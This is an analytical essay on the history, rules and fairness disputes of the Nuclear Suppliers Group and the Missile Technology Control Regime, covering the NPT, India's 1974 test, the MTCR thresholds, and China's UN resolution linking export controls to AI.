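# How long discriminatory supplier regimes last: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the case of frontier AI

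## How the two supplier regimes work

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) are supplier regimes, which are informal groups of exporting states. The members of each group agree on what they will sell, to whom and on what conditions, and each member applies these rules through its own export law. The NSG began in 1975 and has 48 members. It covers materials, equipment and know-how that are used in nuclear power and could also be used in a nuclear weapon. The MTCR began in 1987, has 35 members, and covers rockets and drones that could carry such a weapon. Both rely on technology denial, which means refusing to sell goods or know-how so that a state cannot build a capability, or builds it later. The states whose access to technology is limited by the rules, called constrained states, need not have agreed to them, and many developing countries have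 called both groups discriminatory.

### India's test and the London meetings

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device, which it described as a peaceful explosion. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) traces the device's plutonium to a reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States. A reactor turns part of its uranium fuel into plutonium, and a chemical process called reprocessing separates the plutonium from the spent fuel. Nobody was inspecting this reactor. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) explains that Canada had attached no safeguards to it, partly because the deal predated the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which now inspects civilian nuclear sites.

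The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) was already in force. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states and binds its other parties not to acquire nuclear weapons. But India had not joined, and neither had France, a major exporter that refused to link its sales to a treaty it considered discriminatory. Any arrangement based on the NPT would therefore have left France out.

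Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, discussed holding a separate suppliers' meeting with his planning staff on 31 July 1974. To make agreement more likely, the State Department invited only six other governments: Britain, France, West Germany, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union. France came on the understanding that no permanent institution would result. The seven met in London in 1975, and more governments joined the talks over the next two years. In February 1978 the IAEA published the guidelines on behalf of fifteen of the participating governments.

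The group then held no full meetings between September 1977 and March 1991. Stewart, working from British archives, argues that the group of the 1970s was unfinished. Its members had agreed on a list of goods and most of the conditions of sale, but France would not demand inspections of a buyer's entire nuclear programme, and the Carter administration had turned its attention to reprocessing and to another forum. The suppliers resumed meeting because Iraq, a party to the NPT, was found to have been running a secret weapons programme on imported industrial equipment that no nuclear list covered. France was by then moving towards joining the treaty. In Warsaw in April 1992, the members adopted the inspection rule that France had blocked, a second list of goods, and a procedure for telling one another about refused sales.

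### The treaty, the committee and the group

The NSG is easily confused with the NPT, and even more easily with the Zangger Committee. Article III.2 of the treaty forbids parties to supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, unless the material comes under safeguards. The treaty does not define that phrase, so fifteen supplier states met in Vienna from 1971 to 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to settle what it meant. They produced an itemised list, which became known as the "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards (Zangger Committee working paper, in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026).

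The NSG started from that list and added technology, such as the design information for a reactor, and dual-use items, which have both civilian and weapons uses. Article III.2 leaves out both, as Tropepi (2026) points out in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, delivered for the group's Argentine chair.

| | NPT | Zangger Committee | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Treaty, binding on its parties | Informal, not legally binding | Informal, not legally binding |
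| Began | In force from 1970 | 1971 | 1975 |
| Who takes part | Any state that joins, five of them as nuclear-weapon states | 39 NPT parties able to supply listed goods | 48 governments; France took part from the start while outside the NPT |
| What it covers | Nuclear material and specially designed equipment | The same, item by item | The same, plus technology and dual-use items |
| Inspections it asks of a non-nuclear-weapon buyer | On the material involved in the sale | On the material and equipment involved, where the buyer is outside the NPT | For trigger-list goods, on all nuclear material in the country |

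### One export, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer in a member state wants to sell a foreign electricity company a main coolant pump for a power reactor in a country without nuclear weapons.

The manufacturer has to establish whether either of the group's lists includes the pump. The trigger list covers nuclear material and things made specially for the nuclear industry: reactors and their major components, fuel plants, and plants for enrichment (raising the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction) and reprocessing. The dual-use list covers ordinary industrial goods above some technical level. For example, inverters, which change the frequency of an electric current, are used in lifts and many other machines, but one with an unusually high operating frequency can drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The group's experts therefore word each dual-use entry narrowly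 and revise it as industry changes. According to a Nuclear Suppliers Group presentation (2026), members in 2025 narrowed the temperature range in the entry for turboexpanders, a type of low-temperature gas turbine, and added helium to the entry. Since 2004 the guidelines have also had a "catch-all" clause, which lets a government stop goods on neither list if it suspects they are going to a weapons programme.

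A coolant pump made for a reactor is a trigger-list item, so the full set of conditions in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) applies. The buyer's government, not the electricity company, must give a formal assurance that it will not use the goods for any nuclear explosive. It must also protect its nuclear sites and material against theft and attack. If it passes the pump on to another country, that country must give the same assurances, and for the most sensitive items the original supplier must also consent.

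Under a rule adopted in April 1992, exporters should supply trigger-list goods to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it has an agreement with the IAEA for full-scope safeguards, which means international inspection of all the nuclear material in the country, not only of the items supplied. If inspections covered only a purchased reactor, the government could use engineers trained on it to run a second, uninspected reactor nearby. Non-nuclear-weapon parties to the NPT already accept full-scope safeguards, so the rule added no new obligation for them. It affected the few states with nuclear programmes outside the treaty, chiefly India, Pakistan and Israel, and the members have since exempted India. Under the guidelines, if the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards, the supplier and buyer should work out another form of verification, and a buyer that rejects it should let the supplier take the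 goods back.

If the order were for an enrichment plant, the conditions would be even stricter. The buyer would have to be an NPT party in good standing and, in most cases, have in force the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA wider access. The supplier should seek a binding promise that the plant will not enrich uranium beyond 20 per cent and deliver the machinery in a form that the buyer cannot copy.

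Even when the paperwork is complete, the exporting government must judge whether the goods will contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Principle, which the members added in 1994, it should approve a sale only when satisfied that they will not, whatever treaties the buyer has signed. Iraq, for example, had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still ran a secret nuclear weapons programme.

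The manufacturer then applies to its own government for an export licence, and the government decides after its licensing officers consult other ministries. The NSG takes no collective decisions on licences and has no mechanism for limiting supply, according to its own account of its work, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Most members import nuclear goods, and they must give the same assurances as any other importer.

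Dual-use items face lighter requirements. Under the guidelines, a licensing officer reviewing the export of a laser or a precision machine tool considers whether the item suits the buyer's declared use, whether the buyer has taken part in clandestine purchasing, and whether the goods could leak out through weak export controls in the buyer's country. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* adds that safeguards need to cover only the facility receiving the goods, not the whole country.

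A government that refuses a sale, unlike one that approves it, notifies the other members through an online system that the United States runs. If the buyer then places the same order in another member state, officials there must consult the first government before they approve it. Reitmann explains that without such notices a buyer could shop around until one exporter agreed. After consulting, the second government can still legally approve the sale. The Arms Control Association describes a stronger expectation, that members will refrain from sales identical or similar to those another has denied. The system is probably meant to run on a written duty to consult, backed by an unwritten expectation of restraint.

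### The missile regime and its threshold

The missile regime also began in Washington. Between 1978 and 1980, South Korea, Taiwan and Libya conspicuously tested missiles, Iraq tried to buy rocket stages abroad, and India launched a satellite on its own rocket. In November 1982 President Reagan signed a directive making it American policy to hinder the spread of missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons, and the United States opened talks with the other members of the G7 (Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Japan and West Germany). According to *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank that wants the rules loosened, the seven agreed on the outline by 1985. They announced the regime on 16 April 1987, with little publicity.

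In June 1983 an American working group chose figures to define which missiles the Missile Technology Control Regime should cover, according to an account of the negotiation by Richard Speier that CSIS quotes. A specialist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest nuclear warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms, and the group settled on a payload of 500. It based the range on Korea, the most compact theatre to which such missiles might spread. Planners there would want to keep launchers well back from the front and still hit targets well beyond it, which required a range of about 300 kilometres. The group also proposed an accuracy standard, but the regime adopted only the payload and range thresholds of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres.

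A system that meets both the range and payload thresholds falls into Category I, together with its major subsystems, such as complete rocket stages, engines, guidance sets and re-entry vehicles. Members promise a "strong presumption to deny" exports of these items, and licences are rare. The regime bans outright the export of factories that make them, because a buyer with a factory becomes another supplier. If a larger system contains a Category I part, the guidelines treat the whole system as Category I unless the part cannot be separated, removed or duplicated.

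Category II holds the rest, including propellants, many components, test equipment and some complete but less capable missiles. Governments judge these exports case by case. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* lists what they should consider: whether the buyer seeks weapons of mass destruction, what its missile and space programmes can do, how much the goods would add to those programmes, whether the stated purpose is believable, and whether the sale would breach a treaty. In 1993 the members extended the regime to missiles for chemical and biological weapons, many of which need far less than half a tonne of payload. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) notes that the presumption of denial now applies to a delivery system of any size if there is reason to believe the buyer will use it to deliver such weapons.

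The threshold turns on what a rocket could do, whatever the sales brochure promises. CSIS's phrase is "inherently capable", and a little arithmetic shows why the word matters. A rocket's final speed depends on how much lighter it becomes as it burns its fuel:

speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass) − losses to gravity and air

and the distance it then covers is roughly the square of that speed divided by the acceleration of gravity. Take an invented missile with 1,200 kilograms of structure, 3,500 kilograms of propellant, an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres per second and losses of 600 metres per second. The maker offers it with a one-tonne warhead. The mass falls from 5,700 to 2,200 kilograms, the missile reaches about 1,590 metres per second, and it flies some 258 kilometres, comfortably under the limit. Now the buyer fits a 500-kilogram warhead instead. The mass falls from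 5,200 to 1,700 kilograms, the speed rises to about 1,970 metres per second, and the range becomes roughly 396 kilometres. (The sum ignores the distance covered while the engine burns and assumes that the losses stay the same.) Nobody has touched the engine or the tanks. The missile belonged in Category I all along.

The same reasoning applies to space launchers. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.8 kilometres per second, while a payload thrown 300 kilometres needs only about 1.7. All but the smallest launchers could therefore carry half a tonne over the threshold distance if their owner replaced the satellite with a warhead and changed the flight path. The MTCR's published answers to common questions place space launch vehicles in Category I alongside ballistic missiles, with a presumption of denial whatever the purpose of the export. Elsewhere the MTCR says its controls are not meant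 to impede peaceful space programmes, so long as these could not be used to develop delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction, but that condition leaves little assurance for a state that wants to buy a launcher.

### Common rules without a common authority

Neither regime is based on a treaty. Members make political commitments, which become legally binding only when a government writes them into its own export law. In both regimes, each government also makes its own licensing decisions, which the MTCR (2017) handbook leaves to "sovereign national discretion". The NSG has no secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna keeps its records and arranges its meetings, and Germany hosts its website.

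Neither regime has inspectors. The IAEA's inspectors check the buyers of nuclear goods, but nobody does the same for the sellers. Members learn of a questionable sale from intelligence, the press, or the government that made it. Only national law penalizes exporters that break the rules, and governments that break them face no penalty. In January 2001 Russia sent nuclear fuel to India, although 32 of the NSG's 34 members at the time had declared that the shipment would contradict Russia's commitments.

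The regimes use notices of refusal for much of what enforcement would do elsewhere. The missile regime also has a "no undercut" rule, which CSIS describes as an agreement by all partners to deny an item that any one of them has denied. This removes the commercial incentive to sell what others have refused. The rule works only if governments report their refusals promptly, and the US government's audit office found in 2002 that 65 per cent of the regime's members were failing to do so.

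Both regimes decide by consensus, so every member must agree before the group can change a guideline, add an item to a list or admit a new member. Consensus protects each government from rules it dislikes, which made it easier for France to join the talks in the 1970s. It also lets one government block stricter rules that all the others want, or keep out an applicant for reasons unrelated to exports. Relaxing a rule requires unanimity too, so existing rules are hard to remove. Governments that want more leeway therefore have an incentive to reinterpret a rule instead of repealing it.

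### Survival, growth, erosion and effect

People who argue over whether these regimes "work" are often answering different questions. The easiest to settle is whether a regime survives. Durability here means that a regime continues to exist with rules its members still apply, whether or not those rules achieve their aim. Even then, the answer can depend on whether one looks at a regime's meetings or at its members' export policies. The NSG held no full meeting for more than thirteen years after 1977, yet its guidelines stayed in place throughout.

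The Nuclear Suppliers Group has grown from seven member states to 48, and the Missile Technology Control Regime from seven to 35. A larger group controls more of the world's supply, but more governments can block its decisions, and their views about whom the rules are for may vary more widely.

Erosion is the weakening of a regime's rules. Members can erode a rule by granting a waiver, which exempts one state while the rule still binds the rest, or by reading an old exception more broadly than its drafters intended. They can do this while still meeting and admitting new members, so a regime may be at its largest when its central rule has weakened.

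Effectiveness is the difference a regime makes to whether, when and at what cost states obtain the controlled capability. It is by far the hardest to establish, because it depends on what would have happened if the suppliers had sold freely. The Arms Control Association reports that the missile regime has received credit for hindering programmes in Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iraq, Libya, South Africa, South Korea and Syria, but shortages of money, war and changes of government could each have done so too. Licence statistics are of limited help, because a buyer refused in one country may have found the part in another, and a buyer who expected a refusal may never have applied.

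## What is unequal in the regimes, and what excluded states say

Excluded states object that members of the supplier regimes sort states by something other than the danger of a particular sale, and give those left out no part in the sorting. Few governments object to export licensing itself, although it also discriminates by approving some buyers and refusing others. The excluded states' complaint combines three inequalities: who may possess the capability, who writes the export rules, and who receives exceptions from them. A state can lose on one and gain on another, so two governments may both protest against discrimination but want opposite remedies.

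### Possession, rule-making and exceptions

The inequality in who may possess nuclear weapons comes from the NPT. Under Article IX, a nuclear-weapon state is one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so, most recently China, a little over two years before the cutoff. India did not test a device until 1974, so it could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons, unless the parties amended the treaty.

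The NSG's members took that line from the treaty. Their full-scope safeguards rule applies only to buyers that the treaty counts as non-nuclear-weapon states. A member may therefore sell a reactor to China without requiring inspections of China's whole nuclear programme, but may not sell the same reactor to Pakistan without them. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and had to use a cut-off date already past, because a future one would have given governments a reason to hurry a test. That justifies the cut-off as a way to stop the number of nuclear states from rising, but it does not show that the five have a better claim to the weapons than anyone else.

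Unlike nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles are not prohibited or limited by any international treaty, as Kolja Brockmann noted in 2021 for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. They therefore have no cut-off date, and every state may legally build them. Members of the MTCR keep their own missiles but presume against sales to others. Their refusals are harder to justify to buyers than those of nuclear suppliers, who can usually point to the buyer's promise not to build nuclear weapons. A supplier that refuses to sell Indonesia a rocket stage cannot point to any Indonesian promise not to build rockets.

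Rule-making is unequal in both regimes. The NSG's 48 governments set the nuclear guidelines by consensus, and the other 145 members of the United Nations can read them but have no vote. The missile regime excludes 158 UN members from setting its guidelines. Some current members were once outside, including Brazil, which now belongs to both regimes.

The largest exception is the NSG's 2008 waiver, which exempted India from the full-scope rule. A less obvious one is in the guidelines for sales of enrichment technology, which normally require the buyer to have an Additional Protocol but accept a regional inspection arrangement instead. This wording suits Argentina and Brazil, which run a joint nuclear inspectorate and had no Additional Protocol when the group adopted the clause in 2011. Both were members and could have blocked a stricter text.

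| | Possession | Rule-making | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Has nuclear weapons; outside the NPT, tested too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state | In the MTCR, not in the NSG | Waiver from the full-scope rule |
| Israel | Widely believed to have nuclear weapons; outside the NPT | In neither | None |
| Pakistan | Has nuclear weapons; outside the NPT, tested too late | In neither | None |
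| Indonesia | Gave up the option by joining the NPT | In neither | None |
| Brazil | Gave up the option by joining the NPT | In both | Alternative to the Additional Protocol |

A state's formal position under the rules does not reliably predict how loudly it complains. India, the state most closely associated with the charge that the regimes discriminate, now has the most valuable exception. Indonesia has kept all its commitments under the treaty but has neither a vote nor an exception. Pakistan is at a disadvantage in every column, although suppliers can point out that the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Israel's entries are no better than Pakistan's, yet Israel is more often the target of protests about double standards than the state making them.

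### Singh's case against "nuclear apartheid"

*Against Nuclear Apartheid*, an essay by Jaswant Singh published in *Foreign Affairs* in autumn 1998, is the best-known statement of the excluded states' complaint. India had carried out five nuclear tests that May. Singh was then a senior adviser to the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, and soon became foreign minister.

The nuclear powers say they keep their weapons because deterrence protects them. Singh asked why deterrence should fail in India if it works in the West. Singh thought India had as much cause for worry as any of them, with China to the north, Pakistan to the west, and no ally's nuclear weapons to protect it. The rule allowed China an arsenal and forbade India one because of when each had first tested a weapon, regardless of the threats they faced or how they had behaved. Singh also argued that the five nuclear powers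 had no intention of disarming, since the treaty's parties had extended it indefinitely in 1995 and so made a temporary division permanent. Singh concluded that India's security required either disarmament by everyone or "equal and legitimate security for all".

The argument that deterrence entitles India to nuclear weapons is stronger than its critics usually allow. A government that calls its own weapons stabilising should explain why the same weapons would be destabilising elsewhere, and having acquired them first is not an explanation. But the argument applies equally to any other state. Pakistan could use it against India word for word, and so could Iran or Indonesia. Singh would presumably have answered that the only consistent position was to seek a world without nuclear weapons. That position is respectable, but it was awkward to take within months of India's testing five nuclear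 devices.

The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, almost entirely because of American and Russian reductions. The claim that the nuclear powers have done nothing in return is therefore too strong, but none of the five has disarmed or set a date for doing so.

The word "apartheid" fits the treaty badly. Black South Africans never agreed to apartheid and could not opt out of it, whereas states choose to join the NPT and may leave on three months' notice. India chose not to join. The comparison fits the supplier regimes better, though Singh's title does not mention them, because exporters can refuse to sell to a country whether or not it has agreed to the rules. From 1992 the NSG's members would trade with India only if it accepted the same inspections it would have accepted by joining the treaty. Even so, refusing to sell something to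 a country is milder than forbidding the country to have it, and India built its arsenal without the suppliers' permission.

### The treaty's promise of peaceful use

States inside the treaty have a different complaint, based on Article IV. The article recognises the "inalienable right" of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", provided they respect the treaty's ban on spreading or acquiring nuclear weapons. It also gives parties the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, which they all undertake to facilitate. These provisions were a large part of what countries received in return for giving up nuclear weapons.

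The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, restated the argument on 4 May 2026 at the treaty's review conference in New York, where Indonesia spoke for the members that are parties to the treaty. In its statement on peaceful uses, the group objected to "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries, "including through non inclusive and targeted export control regimes" (Non-Aligned Movement, 2026). The complaint covers both who writes the rules and which states they are aimed at. The group also claimed that every state has a sovereign right to the full nuclear fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing, the two technologies that suppliers guard most closely.

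The Non-Aligned Movement (2026) gave the legal reasoning in a companion statement on safeguards the same day. The treaty requires a test of whether a programme is peaceful, and its parties agreed that the test would be a comprehensive, or full-scope, safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The movement argues that a party with such an agreement has passed the test, so further restrictions on sales to it are inconsistent with the "letter and spirit" of the treaty.

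This reasoning is consistent with the NSG's full-scope rule, which requires the inspections that the movement calls the universal standard. It conflicts with two conditions the suppliers have added since: the Additional Protocol as a requirement for enrichment sales, and the Non-Proliferation Principle of 1994, under which a buyer's treaty commitments are not enough. The movement is also wary of further conditions. It asked that small modular reactors, a new type of factory-built power plant, not bring "implicit expectations or new benchmarks" that would disadvantage developing countries.

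Suppliers answer that the test can fail, as it did in Iraq. The treaty also forbids the nuclear-weapon states to assist anyone else towards a weapon "in any way", and Article IV makes the right to peaceful use conditional on the treaty's core prohibitions. The central dispute is whether the right to take part in the "fullest possible" exchange obliges any particular government to sell any particular thing, and it probably does not. An exporter with evidence that a buyer is cheating can refuse without breaching Article IV, and even one with only reasonable suspicions can argue for refusing. A general policy of denying a whole class of technology to states in good standing is much harder to reconcile with the text, and suppliers come close to such a policy on enrichment.

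The movement's other demands are hard to reconcile with Singh's. It called on the suppliers to enforce, "without exception or further delay", a complete ban on nuclear transfers to states that are outside the treaty and whose facilities are not under safeguards. It expressed concern that some of those states had obtained nuclear technology, particularly from nuclear-weapon states. India belongs to the movement but not to the treaty, so it had no part in this statement, which was made on behalf of the treaty's parties. Singh wanted the suppliers to stop penalising India for being outside the treaty, while Indonesia and its partners want them to stop rewarding states for being outside it. The 2008 waiver eased the complaint about penalties but strengthened the one about rewards, and any new waiver, for Pakistan for instance, would do the same.

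On one point, the movement sought equality through stricter rules for the five nuclear powers. It asked them to accept full-scope safeguards, under which the IAEA would inspect all their civilian and military nuclear material. At present they open only the facilities they choose to offer. Full inspection would remove a visible double standard, but safeguards are meant to detect attempts to acquire nuclear weapons, so they would reveal little in countries that already have them.

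### China's resolution at the United Nations

In 2021, China proposed a UN General Assembly resolution on this complaint. *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution* (Zhang, 2021) described it as China's first arms control proposal at the United Nations in thirty years. The resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (UN General Assembly, 2021), passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The Assembly has since adopted it three more times.

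| Date of vote | For | Against | Abstaining | No vote recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 | 30 |
| 7 December 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 | 18 |
| 2 December 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 | 11 |

Between 2021 and 2024 the resolution gained 27 votes, and its support rose from two fifths of the UN's 193 members to more than half. Opposition did not shrink. Abstentions fell by eight and the number of states recording no vote fell by nineteen, so in net terms most of the new support came from governments that had not voted in 2021. The 2021 vote took place on Christmas Eve, which may explain some of the absences. The rise in support is real, but it is weaker evidence that governments changed their minds than the totals suggest.

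China also softened the text. The 2022 version called for control arrangements to be open to all states, which would have ended selective membership. The UN General Assembly (2024) asked instead that they be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates", which members of either regime could claim they already were. The Assembly still expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries, and about attempts to impose unilateral measures through non-proliferation arrangements. The resolution names no regime and, like Assembly resolutions generally, creates no legal duty to sell anything. The Assembly mainly called for more talks, perhaps leading to "guiding principles".

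China speaks for excluded states, though it is itself a member of one of the two regimes. It has belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2004, and under the consensus rule it can veto any change to the nuclear guidelines. It is outside the missile regime, and Brockmann thought it highly unlikely that the members would agree to admit it. In its *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) accepted that necessary export controls serve non-proliferation, affirmed every state's sovereign right to have them, and cited the regimes' own guidelines in support of its position. It did not reject the suppliers' groups, but angrily accused "a certain country" of wanting to rebuild CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western governments kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc.

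The ministry also defined the subject much more broadly than reactors and rockets, listing electronics, communications and aviation among the fields where developing countries need access. It answered the argument that export controls touch less than one per cent of world trade by saying that this one per cent is the cutting-edge equipment that would let poorer countries catch up. It added that most of the applications exporters refuse come from developing countries, but gave no figures. Such figures would be weak evidence of discrimination, because the states that suppliers suspect of weapons programmes have also mostly been developing countries. Better evidence would compare refusals for similar goods and similar risks.

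The Assembly most recently adopted the resolution on 4 December 2026. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had approved the draft on 31 October, Beijing time, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026). In *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, 万 and 曹 (2026) quoted the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that the resolution had again passed with a high vote, though he gave no count. Linking the resolution to artificial intelligence, Guo said that AI and other new technologies were developing rapidly while the gap between North and South kept widening, and he condemned the building of a "technology iron curtain" through the abuse of export controls. Neither the nuclear nor the missile guidelines were written with AI in mind, but China is using a grievance that developing countries formed over reactors and rockets in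 its own dispute with the United States over computing.

### How the suppliers reply

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's published account describes its guidelines as a common, non-discriminatory standard. This is accurate in a narrow sense, since members that import nuclear goods give the same assurances as outsiders and have no right to a sale. But a uniform rule can still rest on unequal categories, as the full-scope condition does. The waiver makes the claim harder to sustain, because it makes a named exception to the common standard.

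Australia made the most direct denial, writing that there was no evidence that cooperation in any of the regimes had ever led an exporter to deny a sale for peaceful purposes. Australia chairs the Australia Group, a similar regime for chemical and biological goods, and had voted against the resolution and called its premise incorrect. After the first vote, the UN Secretary-General (2022) invited all member states to comment and published replies from 32 governments, not including India, under the resolution's title.

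Australia's claim is a weaker answer than it seems, because it is true almost by definition. As Australia describes it, exporters refuse a licence when they judge that the goods carry an unacceptable risk of ending up in a weapons programme, so they would not consider any sale they refuse safely peaceful. The buyer rarely sees the intelligence behind the decision and has no one to appeal to. If an exporter wrongly suspected an honest fertiliser company, the mistake would not show up in Australia's evidence.

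Australia's better argument was that members share intelligence on suspicious buyers because they trust one another to protect it. If every state could attend, including those seeking weapons, members would share less, and licensing officers with less information would refuse more exports. Opening the regimes might therefore reduce access. Australia's history of its own group also supports the point about speed. In August 1984, after UN investigators had confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons, Australia put controls on eight chemicals that Iraq was seeking. Fourteen other countries followed, but Iraq's buyers exploited the differences between their lists, and in June 1985 the fifteen met to harmonise them. The treaty banning chemical weapons for everyone did not open for signature until 1993.

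*The MTCR at 30* (van Ham 2017), written for the Dutch institute Clingendael, reports that critics call the missile regime a "discriminatory club" of mainly Western countries running "a de facto missile cartel", and liken it to the NPT with its haves and have-nots. The paper contrasts both with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids the weapons to every party. Yet the Australia Group still operates alongside that convention, and in 2024 the General Assembly was still welcoming calls for a plan to carry out the convention's promise of open trade. Banning the weapons for every party did not end the dispute over who writes the export rules, and disarmament by the five nuclear powers would probably not end it for nuclear goods either.

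The charge of running a cartel is the easiest to answer. A cartel needs control over supply, and Brockmann argues that the MTCR's members never had exclusive control. China has sold missiles to several countries from outside the regime, and Iran and North Korea have built increasingly sophisticated arsenals despite it. Companies also form cartels to raise their profits, whereas governments in the regime ask their companies to give up sales. But the critics Brockmann was answering complained of losing access to civilian rocket and space launch technology, and North Korea's willingness to sell missiles does not help a government that wants to launch a weather satellite. The regime's rules can therefore treat a peaceful buyer unfairly even though it is not a cartel in the economic sense.

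### Does resentment weaken compliance?

Many diplomats assume that states which feel cheated will cooperate less. Governments without nuclear weapons use this idea as a warning, and advocates of disarmament use it to argue that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states should disarm faster. Whether it is true depends a good deal on what counts as cooperation, since breaking a promise, refusing to make a new one and failing to help enforce existing ones are quite different acts.

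In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012), the American political scientist Jeffrey Knopf examined the strongest form of the belief, that disarmament by the nuclear powers makes other states more willing to support non-proliferation. Knopf found confident claims on both sides unconvincing, and concluded that a link probably exists but is modest and varies from state to state. The evidence is hard to interpret. In the early 1990s the American and Russian arsenals shrank, and France, China and South Africa joined the NPT, but the end of the Cold War could explain both. Disarmament might even have the opposite effect on countries such as Japan and South Korea, which rely on American nuclear weapons for protection and might want their own if those weapons disappeared.

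In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013), Nina Tannenwald argues that complaints about justice are more than bargaining tactics, and that an order will be harder to maintain if many of its members regard it as unfair. Her argument is plausible over the long run but hard to test, because a government that objects to a rule for selfish reasons also has an incentive to call it unjust.

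The record of violations gives the claim little support. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all pursued nuclear weapons in breach of the treaty, and their quarrels with neighbours and with the United States explain that better than the wording of Article IX does. Of the more than one hundred non-aligned parties that have protested against discrimination for decades, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. The protesters do not want the rules to lapse either. In December 2024, 105 states voted for China's resolution, which sought to loosen the suppliers' controls, and on the same day 153 voted to call on Israel to join the treaty and accept full-scope safeguards, as reported in the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*.

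Resentment may do more damage when excluded states are asked for a further commitment. In 2002, members of the missile regime sought wider support for their aims through the Hague Code of Conduct, a set of voluntary principles on ballistic missiles open to all states. Van Ham reports that the code has struggled for relevance, partly because its text came from the missile regime's own process, which weakened its legitimacy. But 138 states had subscribed by 2017, so many joined despite its origins. Van Ham also found that subscribers were failing to file the reports they had promised, and a sense of exclusion does not explain why a state would join the code and then neglect it.

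Brazil is the clearest case of a state refusing new nuclear controls on grounds of fairness. In its 2008 defence strategy, the government said it would accept no additions to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on their own disarmament, and it has declined to sign the Additional Protocol. Brazil also had a practical motive, because it wanted to protect the design of its centrifuges from inspectors. By 2008 it was already a member of both supplier regimes and could vote on every rule. Indonesia has no vote in either regime and read out the Non-Aligned Movement's protests in 2026, but it has had an Additional Protocol in force since 1999.

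## Why suppliers hold together without every state's consent

The contrast between Indonesia and Brazil suggests that a government's opinion of a rule poorly predicts whether it will comply, and that a regime may last a long time without the approval of the states it constrains. But a regime cannot last without suppliers, who lose money by refusing sales.

### Consent, acquiescence and coercion

A government consents to a rule if it accepts the rule and could have refused without being punished. It acquiesces if it complies, or at least does not resist, without accepting the rule as right. It is coerced if it complies because another government has threatened to punish it for refusing. These terms apply to sellers as well as buyers, and real cases are often borderline.

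Romania formally consented to the NPT when it signed in 1968, but "acquiesced" is probably the better word. Seven years later its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, told a foreign visitor that Romania had praised the treaty in public but disapproved of it internally, and had signed because the treaty would have gone ahead anyway. He said that if Romania ever had the means to build nuclear weapons and decided to, it would do so "with or without the treaty". *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) quotes the minutes, which are in the Romanian archives. Ceaușescu may have exaggerated his defiance for his guest, but Romania was by then buying technology that would have kept a weapons option open.

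South Korea's retreat from reprocessing is hard to classify as either acquiescence or coercion. In 1975 it was trying to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States told Seoul that it would withhold funding for the reactors it had already sold and end all nuclear trade, and Canada threatened to withhold its own reactors. Seoul began to back down in January 1976. This was coercion, because South Korea was already relying on the American money and the United States used it to change a particular decision, although American officials could say that they were only declining to continue a favour, since no country has a right to another's loans. President Chun Doo-hwan's decision in 1981 to give up the wider effort to acquire a weapons option looks more like acquiescence, because Seoul had run out of alternatives by then.

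France, the seller of that plant, falls between consent and coercion. American diplomats pressed Paris hard, and the French agreed to withdraw their offer provided they received compensation. A government that sets a condition and has it met has normally consented. Despite the pressure, France could still say no. In 1978 it sold Romania hot cells, shielded chambers where technicians can extract plutonium from spent fuel, on easier inspection terms than the Americans had offered, and Gheorghe mentions no penalty.

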